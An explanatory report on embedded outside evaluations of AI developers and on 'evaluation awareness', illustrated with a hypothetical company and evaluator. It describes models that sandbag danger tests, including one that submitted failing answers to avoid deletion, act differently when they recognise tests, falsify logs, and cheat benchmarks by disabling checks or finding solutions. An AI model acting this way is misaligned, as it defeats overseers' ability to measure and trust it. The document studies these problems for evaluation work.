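| Goodfire | What models' internal activity shows about problems in training | Internal activity of models, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
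| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models. Most of this work concerns how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misconduct. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI's capability scores came from the version customers use, although some of the same records could show this.

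Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to undermine their developer and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. An outside test couldn't settle whether models have tried, because the evidence is in OpenAI's records of its own work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around claims. For Quill, such a claim might be that no team at Marlow had scored above 70 per cent on PatchTest before 1 May.

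OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employee interviews only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

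This rule is reasonable because an employee may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's work, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm claims that embarrass it. Suppose one of Marlow's engineers tells Quill that the test checkpoint had extra training, Quill finds no document to prove it, and Marlow refuses to attest to it. Readers would learn that Marlow had refused to confirm something, but not what it was.

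Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a shorter stay of six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask for redactions. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives or to that committee.

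No report from the four assessments appears to have come out by the end of November 2026. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months, if counted from the announcement, end in mid-March.

### Escorts, approved interviews and internal messages

An escort affects conversations much more than documents. OpenAI's code does the same thing whether or not someone is watching the researcher read it, so the July pilot could produce solid findings about the monitoring system. But an engineer who might have complained over lunch about a skipped safety check may not do so in front of a colleague from another department. The escort can also see which files interest the evaluator, which could also be learned from an access log.

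Escorts also reduce the number of people an evaluator meets by chance. In the earlier example, six people knew about the special checkpoint, and a four-month stay had a 62 per cent chance of exposing it. If the escort's route takes Quill past only one of the six, the chance drops to 15 per cent. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether employees should observe embedded teams to stop trade secrets from leaking. Such an observer would follow the evaluators for their whole stay.

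Lists of approved interviewees can remove a whistleblower completely. Suppose Quill interviews 15 of Marlow's 200 employees, the same number of interviews that METR held at Anthropic, and anyone who knows about the special checkpoint says so. If Quill picks the 15 at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the six who know is

$$1-\frac{\binom{194}{15}}{\binom{200}{15}}\approx 0.38$$

If Marlow picks the staff, it can make sure that none of the 15 people Quill meets has seen anything wrong, without telling anyone to lie.

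Apollo's agreement adds another obstacle. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about the company would therefore have to let it know first. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

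Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. This may be the biggest omission for detecting staging. Official documents mostly record what a team decided, while messages can show what it tried first, who objected and which result surprised everybody. Marlow's engineers would probably have celebrated their 76 per cent in such messages, if they did so anywhere.

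Messages also contain medical news, complaints about managers and business secrets, so a company has good reasons not to open all of them. Quill could ask for a narrower search, in which Marlow's security staff search messages from agreed dates for agreed words, such as "PatchTest" and the checkpoint names, while Quill watches. Quill would then see only the matching conversations. Marlow's staff might have used another name for the test, but they'd have had no reason to do so before they expected a search.

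### The promise and the companies' replies

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the four agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners were credible, but he concluded that they don't fulfill Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce describes its own pilot as "not comparable" to such access.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

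OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

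The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot. It doesn't explain why the terms are narrower than the promise, since Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR more. There are also some published starting points, such as AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will follow in documenting its working conditions.

Confidentiality is the stronger argument against long stays, because they increase the risk that evaluators carry trade secrets from one developer to another. Both companies were considering a rule against evaluators working at two laboratories at once, which would reduce this risk without limiting what they see. But the rule would be expensive for the evaluators, because few people have the skills and each developer would need its own team.

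### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October, reports emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

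KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property and called the reasons a pretext. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and had then tried unsuccessfully to get the IT department to remove that access. In an open letter, the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

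In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

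Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders hadn't seen the evidence either.

The dismissals can affect evaluations whichever account is true. An engineer at OpenAI knows that a colleague who worked closely with METR lost his job, but may not know what he did wrong, if anything, so the safest course is to say little. In the example with 15 random interviews, suppose each person who knows about the special checkpoint has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it. Quill then has a 21 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 20 per cent, Quill's chance falls to 9 per cent, even though Marlow has hidden no documents and refused no interviews.

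Marlow could limit the damage by giving its staff a written list of subjects they may discuss with Quill, promising not to punish anyone who stays within it, and letting an outside lawyer decide disputed cases. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that calls for protection from retaliation, along with broad access and independent control of findings.

### Payment and other ties

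METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR discloses on its *Featured Research* page that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce doesn't accept payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

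Faculty's position is different. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes independence from the company being evaluated among its criteria. A consulting company that also earns money from Anthropic's products will find it hard to meet that criterion, however honest its staff are.

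Goodfire has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

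An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report, though they stood by their findings. A fund that several developers had to pay into, with an outside party choosing the evaluators, would deal with both problems, but Anthropic described the system for funding such work as unsettled.

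### When evaluators and staff get used to each other

Staff may work more carefully while an evaluator is around, as hospital staff seem to do during inspections. This effect should weaken over a long stay as people stop noticing the visitor, although nobody has measured how long that takes at an AI company. An evaluator could check for the effect by comparing records from before and during the stay. Suppose Marlow's engineers filled in the required safety form for 60 per cent of training runs in the three months before Quill arrived, 95 per cent in Quill's first month and 70 per cent in its fourth. The 60 per cent would be the best guide to Marlow's routine, as long as the old records are complete.

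Familiarity also affects the evaluators. After four months of shared lunches, Quill's staff may accept an explanation they would have questioned in the first week, or may want to avoid getting a friendly engineer into trouble. But that engineer may also tell them things they wouldn't hear if they kept their distance.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Quill could replace a third of its team every two months, so that the team always includes newcomers as well as people who know where the records are. A team of six would then have to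 train two new people each time, and Marlow would have to approve them and trust them with its secrets.

### Who decides where to look

An evaluator can have excellent access to the wrong part of a company. If Marlow gives Quill four months with the team that builds its safety filters, Quill will see genuine routine work and meet people who speak freely, without Marlow having to stage anything. But Quill will learn nothing about the team next door that prepared the special checkpoint.

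METR's agreement with OpenAI has a partial safeguard against this. OpenAI chose which training run METR would assess, but it used a criterion that outsiders can understand, picking its largest reinforcement learning run to date. An evaluator with access to computing records could check that no larger run existed. A host that offered only "a recent training run" could pick the one with the fewest problems. METR sets its own priorities within the run OpenAI chose.

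Timing can give the host a similar advantage. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report exercise to examine companies as a whole and to repeat periodically, without waiting for a release. With repeated reviews, Marlow would find it harder to schedule its most sensitive work between visits, especially if Quill could ask about the whole period since the last one.

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its stay, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers won't know the reason for a refusal, but if Marlow turned down five of Quill's requests, all for the same checkpoint, they would know to ask about that checkpoint.

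## When the model itself recognises the test

Suppose Marlow gives Quill the checkpoint that customers will get, nobody rehearses the questions or helps the model, and an evaluator inside the company finds nothing wrong. Quill's score can still be misleading if Marlow 4 recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use.

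Checks on the developer can't expose this gap, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. The fingerprints match, and employees have nothing to disclose. An anonymous account hides Quill from Marlow's staff, but the model still reads the tasks, which may look like a test whoever sends them. The score is as wrong as a staged one, but the gap is only staging if a developer makes the model react this way on purpose, as Volkswagen did with its cars. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that people could instruct a model to do worse on a danger test, and that a model could also do so unprompted.

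### Why a clean record may prove little

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much depends on a model behaving the same way in tests and in use. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and will release it only if it never writes insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would deliberately insert security holes. If a misaligned assistant did this in 1 per cent of all tasks, whether in tests or in use, its chance of passing every test would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be very reassuring.

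That calculation assumes that the assistant never recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests and behaves well in those, its chance of passing $N$ tests is

$$P = \bigl(1-(1-r)p\bigr)^N$$

where $p$ is how often it inserts a security hole when it doesn't recognise a test. With even odds at the start, the chance that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned is $P/(1+P)$.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
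|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Tests remain informative when the assistant recognises half of them, but are nearly worthless when it recognises 99 per cent. The formula treats each test separately, which is optimistic if all 1,000 share a format that reveals they are tests. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the assistant only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, so it doesn't need wishes or consciousness.

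### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, or write that a scenario looks artificial and carry on as before. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence for whether the model recognises the test, whether it says so, and whether it changes its behaviour.

| What the model does | How an evaluator can look for it | What remains unknown |
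|---|---|---|
| Recognises a test | Ask it to sort transcripts into tests and real use, or examine its internal activity | Whether it considers the question unprompted |
| Says that it is in a test | Search its written reasoning | Whether it also recognises tests silently |
| Changes its behaviour | Compare similar tests and real tasks, or change only the clue | What caused the change, if the tasks also differ in other ways |
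| Underperforms on purpose | Change whether a high score has bad consequences for the model | How well it could really do |
| Cheats to score higher | Read the records for shortcuts | Whether it knew that it was in a test |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did. A rise in such statements is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how wrong the score is.

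Recognising a test can even make a model's result more accurate. In an example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its release, and planned to give some wrong answers. It then concluded that the task was probably a test of ethics and gave the right answers.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement by giving nine models 1,000 transcripts and asking whether each came from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUROC of 0.83 (random guessing scores 0.5). On transcripts of models using tools over many steps, it reached 0.95, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

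Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five of the most effective questions from a pool of 20 about where a transcript came from. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "test". Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

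An AUROC of 0.89 is far from perfect. If the scores for tests and for real use follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model that mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests would recognise about 54 per cent of tests. But some tests are much easier to recognise than others. On a subset of benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" more than 83 per cent of the time on average.

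Li and colleagues also found two sources of error that make older comparisons between models unreliable. Questions that work well on one model can work badly on another, and this mismatch lowered scores by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model had written the real conversations. Every judge found the ones written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural.

Asking models directly measures what they can recognise, not what they think about during a task. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit if models answer honestly, but nobody has tested whether they do. Internal activity offers evidence that doesn't depend on honesty. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on this activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information was present in each model,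 but not that the model used it.

Models can get better at recognising tests while mentioning it less often. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. If the recognition and disclosure rates come from comparable tests, an evaluator who only searched the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

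Chinese models can also recognise tests. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that they had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

### A rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes described a situation as a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, traces this to part of o3's reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training. The researchers gave alignment tests to versions of the model from that run and counted how often its written reasoning identified the tests as such. The share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though the run included no alignment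 tasks. It stayed at zero on hard engineering tests.

On both kinds of test, the model increasingly reasoned about how someone might score or supervise the task, which the researchers call metagaming. In one scenario, this reasoning became steadily more common while the model wrote about the same amount in total, so the increase wasn't simply a result of writing more.

The model didn't behave better as a result, and in many of the alignment tests its rate of misconduct rose or stayed high throughout the run. The 2025 study had nevertheless found that awareness influenced the finished o3's conduct, so awareness and misconduct can be linked even when their rates don't move together.

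The effect of safety training is harder to interpret. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of attempts and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of the capability run and release. The model may have learned to be honest or not to write down its thoughts about scoring. OpenAI hadn't yet found a way to tell which.

### Deliberate underperformance

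A model that deliberately underperforms on a danger test, which is often called sandbagging, can get the same falsely low score as a weakened checkpoint. OpenAI tested for sandbagging by giving the model questions and a document stating that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. In a control version, a score below the threshold would block it. During the capability run, awareness rose significantly only when a high score would block release, so the model was responding to more than the test's format.

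Misconduct in this test rose from 1.7 per cent of attempts at the end of the capability run to 10.8 per cent in the released o3. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which the model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

If a model that can solve 72 per cent of PatchTest deliberately failed 10.8 per cent of the tasks, it would score about 64 per cent, well below Marlow's threshold. These experiments show that a model can react this way, but not how often models do so in real evaluations, because ordinary danger tests don't state the consequences. Quill could look for the problem by telling the model in half of the runs that a high score is desirable. A large difference in scores between the two halves would be suspicious, but a small one might only mean that the model didn't believe the message.

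### What happens when only the clue changes

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post, reports a more direct experiment on cheating. The task offered the model a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of attempts in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the share went from 57 to 53 per cent.

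Only the sentence changed, so it must have caused the difference in Fable 5.2's behaviour, but it may have acted as a reminder to follow the rules rather than a clue that this was a test. The post calls the work very tentative. It covers one task, and peralice chose this sentence because it seemed the most telling in earlier work. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, so its good conduct in an obvious test of honesty didn't carry over to a test of skill.

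### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by starting from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI tried on four releases with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
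2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to count known kinds of misconduct and look for new ones.
4. Repeat the count on real conversations after release and compare the two.

The new model's awareness of being tested was close to the level in real traffic in these simulations, and far below the level in traditional tests. Among comparable kinds of misconduct whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

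The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment.

Those differences can also show the model that it is being tested. When a model uses tools during the test, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial.

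Real conversations are also a poor source of danger tests, because ordinary users rarely ask for the hardest attack a model could carry out. Quill doesn't have Marlow's conversations either, though Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful forecasts from WildChat, a public collection. For PatchTest, Quill could use faults that programmers have just reported in their own projects. The tasks would be real and new, but nobody would yet have a correct repair to check the answers against.

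### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Evaluators have to invent some dangerous situations, so they check how realistic the scenarios look. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that a realism classifier in version 2.0 of Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, reduced models' awareness of the test by 47.3 per cent.

Editing the text can help too. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes removing or changing revealing phrases and adjusting the models' internal activity. On 200 prompts that models had readily recognised as tests, this combination reversed their behaviour 70.58 per cent of the time on average. But these were small models, which rely mostly on formats and familiar patterns. Changing a few phrases is less likely to work on a larger model whose recognition of a test depends on whether the whole situation makes sense.

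Ivanov, who designs tests for models that scheme against their developers, claims that some of his tests are indistinguishable from real use. Even if he is right, OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise an environment that fooled the previous one.

Evaluators who keep the scenarios in which models don't mention a test may not be selecting for realism, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking models to classify the finished scenarios, as Li and colleagues do, is a useful second check.

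Very realistic tests might make models suspect that real work is a test too. Ivanov considers this an acceptable by-product, because a model that can't tell the two apart has to treat them alike. That view seems right if suspicion makes the model careful, but a model that believes its actions have no consequences might do more harm in real use.

### Comparing the test with real use

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test and in similar real work. The test measured whether a programming agent respects warnings, and the real cases came from Codex records. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

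All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. What they thought the test was for may explain this. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text. In the latter case, they may have taken the warning for a trick. The wrong guesses may also have occurred in the more confusing cases, so they might not explain the whole difference.

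The result contradicts the usual expectation that awareness makes models look safer than they are. It also shows that a misleading test can still be useful, because OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. Quill could use such a test to rank models, but not to estimate how often customers will see a failure.

Hsu and Arnesen matched tests with real cases only approximately. A comparison like theirs also needs records of real use, which come too late to inform a release decision unless the developer has already used the model internally. Rare failures may take months to appear, monitors can miss them, and safeguards may prevent the conduct the evaluator wants to measure. Nobody should wait for a real attack to provide the comparison for a dangerous skill.

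### Suppressing recognition inside the model

An evaluator with white-box access can try to weaken the model's recognition of the test. They find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies the recognition, reduce it and run the test again. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave in the test as it did with real users. Because the researchers had created the difference themselves, they knew how the model should behave if the method worked. This is the best way to check such a method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works on awareness that arises in ordinary training.

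Li and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic suppressed internal features of the model that seemed to represent subjects such as "fake or suspicious content". Stated awareness fell to between 0 and 40 per cent, depending on the feature, while misconduct rose from zero to between 1 and 9 per cent.

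The rise in misbehaviour might be conduct that the model's awareness of the test had been hiding, or suppressing that awareness might have caused it. Participants in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* discuss whether suppression merely makes a model less intelligent. Anthropic compared its results with the effects of random changes to the model's activity, and one participant expects future controls that impair performance as much as the real intervention does. Such controls would rule out general damage but not a more specific side effect, because a model that can no longer notice suspicious content may also fall for requests it ought to refuse.

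Suppression gives clearer evidence about underperformance. Suppose Marlow 4's PatchTest score rises from 45 to 72 per cent when Quill suppresses the model's recognition of the test. Damage to the model would normally lower the score, so Quill would have good reason to think the model had been holding back. If the score didn't change, Quill would learn less, because the intervention might have missed the relevant activity.

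Evaluators who can't rule out test awareness can also decline to give a verdict. Longterm Wiki reports that Apollo Research couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's test awareness was so strong. Declining is better than publishing a reassuring result that nobody can interpret, but it leaves the developer free to release the model without a verdict.

### CAISI's review of cheating

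A model can also score too high without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched records of its past tests for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it. This includes finding the solution somewhere (solution contamination) and satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended work (grader gaming).

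NIST explains that whether a model cheated depends on the evaluator's intent, because any solution the evaluator didn't intend changes what the score measures. A model can therefore cheat without understanding that it is breaking a rule or recognising that it is being tested.

| Test | What models did | Share of records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, security puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
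| SWE-bench Verified, program repairs | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, program repairs | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, known security flaws | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

These shares are minimums. People confirmed every case, as CAISI notes, but the search may have missed others. The records cover different models and different numbers of attempts, so the table can't show which test is easiest to cheat on. Other evaluators have seen larger effects. NIST cites Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

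Cheating on even a few per cent of tasks can decide a result near a threshold. If Marlow 4 honestly repairs 198 of the 300 PatchTest programs and cheats on another 14, its score rises from 66 to 70.7 per cent, and Marlow has to restrict a model that should have stayed below the threshold. Held-out questions don't prevent this if the model can reach the scoring program or find the original repair online.

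CAISI recommends that evaluators read the records of each test with the help of AI tools. Spot checks can easily miss rare cheating. If it occurs in 0.3 per cent of records, reading 100 at random gives only a 26 per cent chance of finding an example. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used language models to search its records because there were far too many for people to read. The reviewing models also make mistakes, so people should check the records they flag and a sample of those they pass.

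CAISI also recommends closing loopholes and stating clear rules in the task. Otherwise, models that do the task as intended are at a disadvantage to models that take shortcuts. But rules against cheating may make a task look more like a test, and the experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests that one sentence can change a model's conduct. Quill would do better to keep the written instructions close to what a real employer would say and enforce the rules through the environment where it can, for example by blocking the internet when the task doesn't need it.

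CAISI wants benchmark makers to specify which tools and information a model may use. If one evaluator allows web searches and another treats them as cheating, their scores for the same model would differ even if both reported honestly.
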